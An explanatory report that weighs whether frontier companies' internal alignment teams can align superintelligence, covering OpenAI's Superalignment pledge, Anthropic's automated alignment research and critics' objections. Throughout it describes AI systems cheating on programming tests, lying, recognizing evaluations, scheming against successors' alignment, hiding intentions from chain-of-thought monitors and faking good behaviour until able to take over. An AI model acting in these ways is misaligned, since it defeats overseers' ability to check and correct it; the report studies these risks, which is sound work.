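# Can an AI company's own alignment team, given enough compute, solve the alignment of superintelligence?

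## The problem, the pledge and the teams today

Superintelligence alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what their developers and users intend when those systems are much more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The intentions have to be acceptable by human standards, and the systems have to act on them even when nobody is watching. In July 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said it would solve the core of this problem within four years, using a new team and a large share of its compute (the computing power used to train, run and experiment on AI models). The team lasted ten months. Its central idea was to have AI systems do the alignment research, and both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic are pursuing that idea today.

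Alignment concerns what a system aims at, not how capable it is. A model can understand an instruction and still pursue something else, such as a high score from whoever grades it. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. Goal alignment is whether the AI tries to accomplish the goal it has been given. Value alignment is the ability to act reasonably on general principles when instructions are unclear or conflict, or when the situation is unfamiliar. Pachocki mostly means value alignment when writing about the long term, and does not think any lab has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

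### Why human ratings may stop working

The standard method in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences. Developers then adjust the first model over many rounds to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

RLHF rewards answers that human raters approve of. That works as long as raters can tell good answers from bad ones, which they can for a recipe or a short summary. But if the answer is a hundred thousand lines of code with one flaw that no reviewer would find, the rater approves it, and training strengthens whatever produced the flaw, whether that was an honest mistake or concealment. Jan Leike, who co-led the 2023 team, told the podcaster Daniel Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* that RLHF "fundamentally assumes that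 humans really understand what the system is doing in detail". If AI systems were doing the work of millions of researchers, people couldn't look at all of it and would miss important bugs.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced the team, said that "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence." This was a forecast, since there was no superintelligence to test them on, though Leike described the belief as widely shared. In a footnote, OpenAI added that two other assumptions might fail, namely that models will generalize well once in use and that they cannot detect and undermine supervision during training.

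According to Pachocki, an AI now usually grades a model's actions against a written specification of good conduct. This avoids the limits of human reading speed but leaves open the question of who checks the grader. Pachocki also calls the approach brittle because it depends so heavily on which situations the training covered. One of Pachocki's examples is a 2026 security incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people, but took other actions that were out of scope and against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them in other settings.

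### What OpenAI set out to solve

OpenAI's stated goal was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". It never listed those challenges under that name, but it did list the work needed to align one system, a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which would then help align its more capable successors. An automated alignment researcher is an AI system that proposes, runs and interprets alignment experiments with little or no human help.

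The first item was a training signal for tasks that people cannot judge unaided. OpenAI's answer was scalable oversight, a set of methods that let people supervise such tasks, usually with help from other AI systems. In debate, for instance, AI systems argue against each other in front of a weaker judge, on the theory that flaws are easier to see once an opponent has pointed them out.

Next to this OpenAI put generalization: understanding and controlling how a model extends what it learned under supervision to tasks that nobody supervises. Researchers study this through weak-to-strong supervision, in which they train a stronger model on the judgments of a weaker one. The weak model stands in for the human and the strong one for the superhuman AI. The usual score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

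PGR = (strong model trained by the weak one − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

For example, a weak model might get 60% of questions right, while a strong model gets 75% after training on the weak model's answers and 80% after training on correct answers. The PGR is then 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak one, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have after training on correct answers.

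OpenAI would next validate the model by checking whether the training had worked. It proposed to automate the search for problematic behavior, which it classed as robustness, and for problematic internals, which it classed as automated interpretability (using AI to work out what a network's inner parts do). As a separate last step, it would deliberately train misaligned models and confirm that its techniques detected the worst kinds of misalignment.

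Two terms important to validation are missing from the 2023 list. Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading a model's written reasoning to detect bad intentions or cheating. It became practical once companies trained models to reason in words before answering, and Pachocki describes it as OpenAI's primary bet for checking its alignment work. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test. One worry is that a model can behave well only when it suspects a test. However, Rohin Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that Google's Gemini models sometimes behaved worse when aware of an evaluation, because they took it for a test of strategic skill.

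Leike told Filan that the automated researcher's work falls into two buckets. One is ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as writing and running experiments, which Leike expected the whole industry to automate anyway. The other is deciding which alignment experiments are worth running and what to do next, and automating that was to be the team's own job. The first bucket overlaps almost entirely with capability research, which aims to make models more able rather than safer, so an AI that can do it can also help build the next AI. When AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their more capable successors, the field calls it recursive self-improvement, or RSI. Handover is the point at which people let AI systems carry on alignment research without being able to check all of it. Leike wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks and keep humans in the loop for the rest,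 so the plan included a handover from the start.

### The pledge

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder who was then its chief scientist, led the Superalignment team with Leike, then the company's head of alignment. OpenAI announced the team on July 5, 2023, and pledged it "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years. Leike told Filan the deadline was "mid-2027".

The pledge's wording is narrower than most retellings of it. "Secured to date" fixes the amount at what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the pledge did not grow as the company bought more chips. The compute was for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and OpenAI did not promise all of it to the new team. That team was its "chief basic research bet", but many other teams were contributing too. According to the half-dozen sources who spoke to Fortune (2024), the team never got close to a fifth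 of even that fixed amount.

OpenAI also distinguished the new team's work from the existing efforts it would add to, which aimed to make products like ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, disinformation, bias and overreliance. That distinction is still useful. In this report, an internal alignment team is a group inside a frontier AI company that uses the company's own models and compute to research alignment. The term doesn't cover worthwhile but different work, such as filtering harmful requests to a chatbot.

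OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left.

### Who does the work now

OpenAI has no team with the old name, but it does have an alignment group, and its 2026 recruiting pages give a fair picture of what the group is for. OpenAI's *Research Program Manager, Alignment* describes a team that works to keep increasingly capable systems controllable and auditable and to prevent catastrophic behavior. Several specialized teams advertise under the same heading:

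- The team in OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* studies how people can supervise, constrain and correct increasingly intelligent systems. It also builds the tools that review code and monitor actions in Codex, the company's coding agent.
- The one in OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* works on training models to follow the user's actual intent, check what they did and report their limitations honestly.
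- The one in OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* measures how far anyone can rely on chain-of-thought monitoring, and its monitors run on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs.

Another role involves building tests for deception, scheming and power-seeking. Job advertisements are evidence of what a team is supposed to do, but not of its size or its share of the compute.

OpenAI also had a Mission Alignment team, which it disbanded in early 2026. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the team had seven employees and existed to promote the company's mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit everyone. That is different from researching how to control it, so the team was hardly Superalignment's successor, although The Next Web called it that. OpenAI uses the word "safety" just as loosely. Its *Safety* news listing for October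 and November 2026 includes new protections for teenagers and action against covert influence operations, along with a post on detecting misalignment in frontier models.

OpenAI has kept the 2023 plan as part of a broader one. It reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028, and argues that such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". The 2023 plan was to build an alignment researcher first, whereas the new target is a general AI researcher that can also do alignment. The new target date is about eight months after the date by which the earlier system was supposed to have helped solve the problem.

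Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has an Alignment Science team, and Leike joined the company after leaving OpenAI. In the job listing *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, Anthropic seeks people to run experiments that help to "understand and steer the behavior of powerful AI systems". The team has recently studied, among other subjects, whether audits before release can catch a model trained to sabotage the company. Anthropic's work also most closely follows the Superalignment plan. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), the company asked whether language models could help to align themselves, and had Claude look for better methods of weak-to-strong supervision. In an August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had automated researchers work on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy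 (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's restrictions).

Those failures already occur in products on sale, but the August study counts as superintelligence work rather than product safety because its purpose was to find out whether AI can do the research. It came out of a fellowship program rather than the permanent staff. Since early 2025 more than 200 fellows have worked with Anthropic's funding and mentorship, so the boundary of the "internal" team is fairly loose.

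Shah and Farquhar describe Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team as the company's main group working directly on technical approaches to existential risk from AI. The team's Amplified Oversight work is aimed most directly at superhuman systems, and studies how a weak overseer can give a strong AI good incentives during training. Most of that effort goes into debate, and the recent experiments are still unpublished. The team's other work has shifted toward Gemini. The team used to avoid Gemini's day-to-day priorities because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. It now thinks that current models probably resemble the ones that will speed up AI research, and that near-future Gemini models might drive that research directly, so fixes to Gemini may carry over to those models. The company's framework for managing severe risks began largely within the team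 and now involves many teams across Google.

DeepMind has also been less enthusiastic about the central idea of automating alignment research. The Decoder reported that it contrasted its strategy with OpenAI's and argued that such automation should be a supporting tool rather than the main goal.

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) differs from the others in that the whole company is the team. Sutskever founded it with others in 2024 after leaving OpenAI and now runs it with Daniel Levy. Its one declared goal is a safe superintelligence, and it says it will advance capabilities as fast as possible while "making sure our safety always remains ahead". In July 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA invested in SSI and agreed to supply systems that will increase SSI's compute tenfold, after getting a rare look at what the two companies called "closely guarded research" in their joint release (NVIDIA, 2026).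 SSI had raised $7 billion by August, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). It has published so little that outsiders cannot tell how much of its work is alignment and how much is capability research. SSI treats the two as one engineering problem, so it might reject that distinction.

### The two positions

Some people think a team like these can succeed without aligning a superintelligence by hand, if it builds an AI researcher useful and trustworthy enough to take the next step and then supplies it with compute. Others think it can't, or that nobody should count on it, because the plan relies on AI systems at the point where people can no longer check them, and because the company is also racing to make those systems stronger. Fortune (2026) found the same split over recursive self-improvement, which some people hope will produce a breakthrough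 in safety and many safety experts fear.

The disagreement comes down to five questions:

1. Does more compute actually yield alignment results, or does progress wait on something that compute cannot buy?
2. Can anyone check that the results are right?
3. Will the company hand over the resources it promised, and will it listen if its own team brings bad news?
4. Will the work be done in time, given that the same automation speeds up capability research?
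5. If one company does find a solution, will the others get it and use it?

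## The case that such a team can succeed

Jan Leike has made the fullest case for success, first at OpenAI and since 2024 at Anthropic. In March 2022 Leike's blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, carried an essay on "bootstrapping" a solution, which means using each AI system to help align a more capable one. The plan that Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced at OpenAI in 2023 rests on the same idea. The argument has four premises:

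1. People only need to align an AI that is roughly as good at alignment research as they are.
2. Judging alignment research is easier than producing it, so people can supervise that AI.
3. Each aligned generation of AI can help to align the next.
4. Once AI systems do the research, compute can replace scarce human researchers.

If all four are true, a team with enough compute can work its way up to an aligned superintelligence, and no human has to solve the final problem unaided. In 2023 Leike told Filan that some version of the plan had an 85% chance of aligning superintelligence, up from 60% a year earlier. The odds on a play-money prediction market were only 15%, but they were for success within four years, which Leike thought could be much harder.

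### A smaller target

Leike has no method for aligning a system vastly smarter than humans, and in August 2023 told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the problem may be too hard for anyone alive today. But people don't have to solve it themselves if they can build an AI that matches the best alignment researchers and can trust it to do the work honestly. Building such an AI is a more modest goal, which Leike gave as one of five reasons for optimism in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022).

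Leike told Filan that researchers could assemble whole projects from small tasks done by an AI. After finishing a paper, for example, a team could ask the AI to suggest the next experiment, then to write the code, and later to interpret the results. The AI could suggest a good experiment in a few paragraphs, without any goal that lasts longer than the answer. In training, researchers would reward a suggestion that seemed better than their own ideas, instead of waiting years to see whether the project succeeded. So the AI could be very useful without pursuing the long-term goals that Filan had raised as a danger.

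An AI that does its work in small pieces will probably be less capable than one trained on whole projects. Researchers call this kind of loss an alignment tax. A company selling a chatbot can't accept much of it, because customers would switch to a competitor. But an automated alignment researcher only has to be more useful to the team that runs it than hiring more people would be.

Filan also asked whether there would be any problems left to solve. An AI that is creative, plans ahead and knows a lot about misalignment might already be dangerous, and aligning it would then be the hard part. The plan works only if AI systems acquire the useful skills before the dangerous ones. Leike answered that nobody knows the order in which they will acquire these skills, so developers should measure them. They can compare how much a model helps with research against how convincingly it lies, or how well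 it could copy itself out of the company's data centers.

Leike had two more reasons to think the smaller target was achievable. Language models learn from human writing, so they start with a lot of information about what people value, which an AI trained only on games would lack. RLHF had also worked much better than Leike expected. OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and people preferred the responses of a small version of InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was about 100 times larger. This is good evidence that people can align models whose work they understand, but weaker evidence that they can align an AI that does research at a human level.

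### Judging research is easier than producing it

Picking a good phone is easier than building one, and reviewing a paper takes less work than writing it. Leike thinks alignment research is also easier to evaluate than to do, so people could recognize good work that they couldn't have produced themselves.

In a talk called *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike described a codebase, written by a language model, that people can't reliably check alone. If a second model points to a suspicious line, they only have to decide whether that line contains a bug. That judgment is simple enough for people to train the second model with ordinary RLHF. People and the bug-finding model can then supervise the first model together. In principle, they could then train a better assistant and use it to supervise harder work, a method called recursive reward modeling.

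OpenAI tried a simple version of this in 2022. Leike told Wiblin that the researchers asked people to find flaws in summaries, and gave some of those people criticisms written by a GPT-3.5 model. The criticisms helped people find 50% more flaws. Not all the criticisms had to be right, because people could ignore the bad ones.

Summaries are easy to check compared with alignment research, where experts often disagree about the right answer. Leike's way around this is to plant the flaws. Researchers take a piece of work, add a subtle error, and see whether a person with AI help can find it. They know which version is worse because they made it worse. They can also test whether the assistant reports everything it can detect:

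discriminator-critique gap = share of flawed samples a model can pick out − share where its written criticism names the flaw

The discriminator and the critic start from the same base model. If the discriminator detects 90% of the flawed samples but the critic names the flaw in only 60%, there is a gap of 30 percentage points, where the model has information about flaws that it isn't giving to its supervisors. A small gap is reassuring because it suggests that a model would also report a flaw that another copy of itself planted.

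However, judging research can be easier than doing it and still be too hard. Leike accepts that reviewers of ordinary science have sometimes missed fake research for decades. For the plan to work, people with AI help have to judge research well enough to catch the errors that matter. That is a stronger claim than that phones and papers are easier to judge than to produce.

### Each generation helps with the next

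Leike told Wiblin that the problem is how to align "GPT-N+1", the model after the current one. If human researchers can do that, an AI as capable as them should be able to do it too. Once the researchers have aligned such an AI, it can work on aligning its successor, which can work on aligning the one after that.

In 2023 the team's practical test was to make the next model, GPT-5, more aligned. Leike said the team had already tried to get research help from GPT-4, including by training it on alignment data, but it wasn't smart enough to be much use. If GPT-5 wasn't smart enough either, they would try again with GPT-6. In the meantime, improving each model's alignment would show whether their methods worked on a real system.

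The first automated researcher would therefore start with problems easier than aligning superintelligence. It might design better training data for its successor, or better tests for deception. Leike expected the eventual solution to look very different from current methods, and told Filan that it might include formal verification (mathematical proof that a system has some property) or a learning algorithm with theoretical guarantees. Today's researchers don't know how to produce either for a superintelligence, but later automated researchers might.

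At each step in this chain, people have to be confident that the new model is aligned enough to trust with alignment research. Leike worried more about measuring alignment than about improving it, because no company would want to release a model that it knew was trying to take over. The more likely danger is a model that is "probably fine" when releasing it would earn a fortune and the experts are still unsure. Leike proposed using several independent checks. For example, researchers could train a model with scalable oversight, then use interpretability tools that had played no part in the training to check it for signs of deception. They would also publish the results and ask outsiders for feedback.

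A company might also get through the early steps without fully solving alignment. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes safeguards that would let developers notice and correct a misaligned early AGI system. On this view, an early model can have faults as long as people catch them before relying on it to align a more powerful one.

### Compute in place of researchers

Leike's team had about 20 people in 2023, and he didn't expect it to pass 100 within four years. He planned to get the extra labor from AI, in the form of "millions of virtual people". A company can't hire and train that many experts, but it can run more copies of a model by buying more chips.

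The possible gain depends on how much work people still have to do. If AI takes over a share *a* of the work and people do the rest at their old speed, total output can rise by at most this factor:

maximum speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − *a*)

Automating half the work would at most double research output. Automating 90% allows up to ten times as much research, 99% up to 100 times, and 99.9% up to 1,000 times. This is why Leike wanted to automate nearly everything.

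Explaining what each part of a neural network does is one task that can already use a lot of compute. Leike described an experiment in which OpenAI had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of the roughly 300,000 neurons in the much smaller GPT-2, which nobody would have hired people to do. GPT-4 also scored the explanations by using them to predict when each neuron would activate. This automatic score let researchers test whether a better model or method improved the explanations. Most of the explanations were poor, so the experiment showed that compute could produce a lot of interpretability work, but not that it could produce much understanding.

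Anthropic now makes the same argument about its own staff. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, write that the company has far more promising research directions than people to pursue them. Time its researchers spend on well-defined problems is therefore unavailable for vaguer ideas that need human judgment more. On one well-defined problem, weak-to-strong supervision, the team's AI agents outperformed human researchers. The team expects the bottleneck to become designing metrics that agents can improve without gaming them.

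The same automation would speed up capability research. Leike argued to Filan that alignment would gain more, since it has far fewer people and would no longer be limited by its size. But alignment will still be the smaller field if the company gives nearly all its compute to capability research. Leike presented OpenAI's 20% pledge as the assurance that the compute would be available.

Leike also didn't think compute was the only thing missing. In 2023 none of the team's methods were ready for use at scale. If the team ever reached the point where it only needed more chips, Leike told Wiblin, "we've mostly won".

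### Why work inside a company

The four premises leave open who should employ the researchers. The argument for an AI company is that it has the models, computers and engineers, and decides how to train and release its systems.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) cites access to the most advanced models as a major reason the company exists. Some of the most serious problems may only appear in models near human level. Some safety methods, including debate, only work on large models, and researchers need to know how a method's effects change as models grow. Finally, if large models prove very dangerous, people will need strong evidence of the danger, which Anthropic expects to get only from experiments on large models.

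A company's own alignment team can work on its models in ways that a paying customer can't. A customer can send prompts and read the answers over the internet, but Anthropic says it has to develop models itself to do interpretability, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Leike made a similar point to Wiblin about GPT-4, which OpenAI's alignment researchers had been able to study and train before its release. They also had engineers who knew how to run large experiments, and other teams that could scale up a promising method.

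Working inside the company also lets researchers change the next model. *Alignment is not solved*, an essay Leike published on January 22, 2026, describes how Anthropic's researchers found that one training dataset was making Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognize tests, so they removed it. The finished model showed less evaluation awareness and was less misaligned. Outsiders might have noticed the problem, but they couldn't have removed the dataset.

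Anthropic admits that this strategy requires it to build the most advanced models in order to study them, which could speed up the release of dangerous technology. But it says that too much caution would leave safety researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. *The Checklist*, a later essay by an Anthropic researcher, concludes from this that a failed training run or a shortage of compute would also be a setback for safety.

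The argument allows for some alignment research to happen outside companies. Leike told Wiblin that outsiders could do good interpretability work on smaller or open models, and told Filan that audits should be independent because people easily convince themselves of what they have an incentive to believe. Leike also didn't claim that a company's alignment team would have the final say. At OpenAI in 2023, the board could decide whether to release a model.

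### Leike's case in 2026

Leike's 2026 essay is subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable". Leike became nervous in early 2025, when companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. One theory of misalignment predicted that this would produce agents that pursued their own goals and hid them. Some early results looked bad. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 had record rates of deception. Leike wrote a worried memo to colleagues at Anthropic, and now says it "didn't age well".

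Leike's main evidence comes from automated audits. One AI puts the model being tested into a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that the model could prevent only by harming people, and tries to get it to misbehave. Another AI then judges what the model did. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May. Opus 4.5 improved on it in November, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5. Leike calls the audits very imperfect but the best measure available. Anthropic also looked inside its models to estimate how much of the improvement came from their recognizing the tests, and concluded that it was a fairly small part. Leike couldn't vouch for other companies' models.

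Simple fixes worked surprisingly well. To stop Claude from acting against its users or developers when working as an agent, Anthropic added some training examples, reinforcement learning tasks and artificial data for its reward model. In its tests, this misbehavior fell to about zero with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there. That is encouraging, but the tests covered only situations Anthropic thought to include, and only models whose actions people could still read and understand.

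Leike describes this as alignment "on easy mode". He reports much less progress on the hard version, where people no longer understand a model's actions. Anthropic spent much of 2025 on scalable oversight for "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear way to tell a right answer from a wrong one, with little success. The researchers aren't sure why, but their best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which they have correct answers don't benefit from reasoning, so their methods have little to improve.

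Leike has two answers to the serious concern that automated alignment research is itself a hard fuzzy task. Researchers can already measure progress in several areas, using PGR for weak-to-strong supervision and audits for the alignment of finished models. They can also make up for an AI's poor research taste (its sense of which ideas are worth pursuing) by having it try many ideas, keeping the interesting results and repeating those experiments many times. Leike adds that decisions about taste take very little of the team's time. If they took 5%, for example, automating everything else could allow up to 20 times as much research.

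Claude was already doing a lot of this work by January 2026. It wrote almost all the research code, ran standard experiments mostly by itself, and read most of the model transcripts. It had also passed the alignment team's interview on research ideas. But when Opus 4.5 came out, Anthropic's alignment managers said in an informal poll that they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools, which is a substantial benefit but far from a tenfold increase in research.

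Others at the companies have reached similar conclusions. OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that models had become better aligned as they grew more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, one of Leike's colleagues at Anthropic also considers most current models pretty well aligned and expects the hard part to come later. OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher still relies on the same basic argument.

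Some of the optimists think a lot depends on effort. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with international coordination and heavy investment in safety. Leike also warns in his essay that recursive self-improvement has begun and may leave little time to finish the work.

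### What would refute the premises

All four premises are at least partly empirical. The part that comes closest to being true by definition is that an AI as good as human alignment researchers could solve whatever those researchers could solve. These observations would count against the rest:

- **The smaller target is enough.** This would fail if models learned to deceive their developers or escape their control before they were much help with alignment research. Tests that compare the two kinds of skill could show it.
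- **Research is easier to judge than to produce.** Researchers could plant errors in alignment papers and give reviewers the best AI help available. The premise would be in trouble if reviewers kept missing serious errors, especially if they missed more of them as the models improved. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect fuzzy tasks to cause this kind of failure even when the AI isn't trying to sabotage the work.
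- **Each generation can help align the next.** The evidence against this would be a new model that stayed misaligned despite the best efforts of people and an aligned predecessor. A hidden failure would be worse, because the new model would pass its tests and then give bad advice about its own successor.
- **Compute can replace researchers.** A company could double the number of AI researchers and count how many of their findings hold up on other models. If that number barely rose, or if people had to spend most of their time checking the results, more compute wouldn't solve the shortage.

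The argument for working inside a company can also be tested against evidence. It would be much weaker if outside researchers using open models found and fixed the same problems just as quickly.

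## The case that it cannot

Most technical critics accept that current models behave fairly well and that AI can do useful research. But they doubt that a company can get from there to an aligned superintelligence by having each AI help align the next. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith went through most of their objections in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He thinks people have "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely, but that they could easily fail.

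### Circularity

An AI that does alignment research could do a lot of damage if it didn't want the research to succeed. It could plant a flaw in its successor's training, or report that a dangerous successor had passed its tests. So people should rely on it only if it is already aligned, but alignment is what they wanted its help with.

Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, describe a chain in which each AI provides evidence that its successor isn't scheming (strategically pursuing a hidden objective). No earlier AI can provide evidence about the first one, so people have to judge it. If they miss that it is scheming, the evidence about every later AI will depend on a schemer.

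Leike responds by proposing a smaller target than an aligned superintelligence. In a passage quoted in *Lessons from Jan Leike*, he asks only that people can trust the first AI researcher to do its job well "because it's sufficiently aligned". Carlsmith argues that this target is no harder to reach, since an aligned superintelligence could do alignment research at a human level, and anyone able to build one could therefore also build an aligned AI researcher. He thinks the smaller target is in fact much easier.

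People might also get useful work from an AI they don't trust. Carlsmith compares it to an employee whose code the company reviews. The review may catch honest mistakes but miss bugs the employee tries to hide, so the company also needs some reason to think the employee isn't hiding any. Without such a reason, it could use only work it can check very thoroughly. Carlsmith finds it frightening to rely on scheming AIs for alignment research, and would first look for another plan.

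These replies show that the plan isn't circular by definition. It would be circular in practice if people needed a lot of help from AIs that were already expert researchers to build the first trustworthy one. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build it without that help, because they don't need to make great advances in physics to build an AI that does physics. However, this comparison works better for skill than for trust, because a physics AI can prove its skill by making correct predictions, but a good alignment paper doesn't prove that the AI that wrote it is honest.

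### How small risks add up

Even with a trustworthy first AI, the plan needs every later step to work. If each generation aligns its successor with probability *p*, the chance that *n* generations all succeed is:

P(all succeed) = *p*ⁿ

With *p* = 0.95 and ten generations, the chance that every step succeeds is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Each step looks fairly safe, but there is about a 40% chance that at least one fails. Raising *p* to 0.99 raises the chance of complete success to about 0.90.

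This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, so that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the next. But a company would probably use similar methods each time. If a method either works for all ten generations or fails for all of them, the chance of complete success is 0.95 instead of 0.60. The steps could also get harder as the models become more capable. If *p* starts at 0.99 and drops by one percentage point per generation, reaching 0.90 at the tenth, the chance of complete success is about 0.57.

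Independence matters for the tests as well. Suppose a company uses three tests, and each misses a misaligned model 10% of the time. If the tests are independent, all three will miss it only 0.1% of the time. If they share a blind spot, that figure could be close to 10%. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI that writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor isn't scheming. The papers might all depend on one mistaken theory of how AI systems behave, which would make them weaker evidence together than they appear.

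Error correction could improve the odds a lot. Suppose people catch a failed generation with probability *c*, and can then try once more with the same chance of success. The probability of success at each step becomes:

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *c* × *p*

Over ten generations, that gives:

| Chance of success per attempt | No failures caught | Half caught | 80% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
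| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

A team that uses the weaker method and catches 80% of its failures does almost as well as a team that uses the stronger method and catches none. But the team has to catch each failure while it can still retrain or shut down the model. One missed failure also makes the next more likely, because the misaligned model will help test its successor.

### Research that looks right but isn't

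John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks people would miss many of the failures. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), he criticizes work on using AIs safely even if they are plotting against their developers. He thinks the most likely route to disaster is "slop, not scheming". In his scenario, a company's alignment team asks an early AI how to align a superintelligence, and the AI, without trying to deceive anyone, gives an answer that looks good but is wrong. The team can't safely build a superintelligence to test the answer, so it accepts the answer and the company goes ahead.

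Wentworth also describes more careful teams that reach the same outcome. One asks the AI to criticize its own proposal and gets convincing arguments with subtle flaws, because finding an argument that persuades a few particular researchers is easier than solving the problem. Another uses clever tools to establish that the AI isn't scheming, but the AI's answer can still be wrong.

In an earlier essay, *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), Wentworth argues that the problem with outsourcing is the customer's ignorance. The essay starts with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some of them in green ink. The client doesn't know enough to see that this is impossible, and so couldn't pick a good expert or notice mistakes in the work and fix them by trial and error. Wentworth advises human researchers to learn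 more about aligning superhuman AI themselves, since even partial understanding would make them better clients.

Experts already have trouble judging each other's work on alignment. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risk from superintelligence, who points out that people spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or the researcher Paul Christiano. Both were honest and human, and people still couldn't tell who was right. Yudkowsky expects people to do worse at judging AIs, which he calls "aliens who are possibly lying".

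Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI errors could be harder to spot than human ones:

- Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- Some mistakes will be unlike those people make. An AI might name a file "scheming_test.py", for instance, and so tell the model under test what the test is for.
- AIs can produce so much research that reviewers have to rush.
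- A solution for superintelligence might depend on concepts that no human can follow.

The usual reply is that checking an idea is easier than having it. A reviewer of Wentworth's 2023 essay wrote that if this were mostly false, someone who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else. The reviewer thought a very cautious developer might benefit somewhat from AI advice, but a reckless one would probably ask its AI about alignment and then carry out whatever reckless plan came back.

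Buck Shlegeris, a leading advocate of AI control, replied to the 2025 essay that scheming still deserves a large share of safety research. Wentworth expects scheming in early systems to be unlikely or fairly easy to fix, while Shlegeris expects the opposite. About eight months later, Wentworth noted that they had identified this disagreement but hadn't debated it.

Carlsmith's reply is more useful here, because he asks which kinds of research people can check. He divides research into three kinds:

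- **"Number go up"** research has a score that shows whether the work improved anything. A lot of capability research is like this.
- **"Normal science"** has no single score, but experiments or mathematical proofs can show that an idea is wrong. People have a good record of judging this kind of work.
- **"Conceptual research"** has neither, so people can only think about it and argue. Philosophy and futurism are examples, and experts in these fields can disagree for a very long time.

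Carlsmith thinks much of alignment research is normal science. For example, researchers can test whether punishing a model for writing down bad intentions stops it from cheating or only teaches it to hide them. He would automate this kind of research first, then use it to find better ways of checking conceptual research. For instance, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the AI to rediscover them. If they could, people might be able to supervise work they don't fully understand.

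This would reduce, but not eliminate, the research that people have to take on trust. Someone still has to judge from all the evidence whether the next model is safe, and Carlsmith agrees that this is partly conceptual work. Leike has also reported little success in training models on tasks with no clear right answer. The critics therefore have the stronger argument for now, at least about the final safety judgment.

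### No second try

Scientists often correct their mistakes later, but in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that alignment researchers won't get that chance. If developers badly align an AI that is powerful enough to take over, they argue, nobody will be left in a position to learn from the mistake. Yudkowsky calls the first attempt to align such an AI the "first critical try".

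Researchers can still run as many experiments as they like on weaker systems, but a weak AI may behave well only because it would lose if it turned against people. The methods have to work the first time an AI could win. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't repair after launch. More compute would let an alignment team run more tests on weaker systems, but it wouldn't let the team try again if its methods failed on an AI that could win.

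Carlsmith agrees that nobody can safely run the most important test, which is to give a superintelligence a real chance to take over and see what it does. But people often make good predictions about situations they haven't observed. If he knows Bob well, he can be confident, before handing Bob a butcher's knife, that Bob won't stab him with it. So critics have to explain why the chance to take over would change how the AI behaves, not just say that the situation is new.

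An AI might fake good behavior until it can take over, or manipulate its own internals to fool interpretability tools. New abilities might also bring problems that weaker models never had. Carlsmith takes these possibilities seriously, but thinks experiments could help with all of them. He thinks people might even be able to experiment on a superintelligence, because it would be easier to contain if they only scanned its internals and didn't put it to work.

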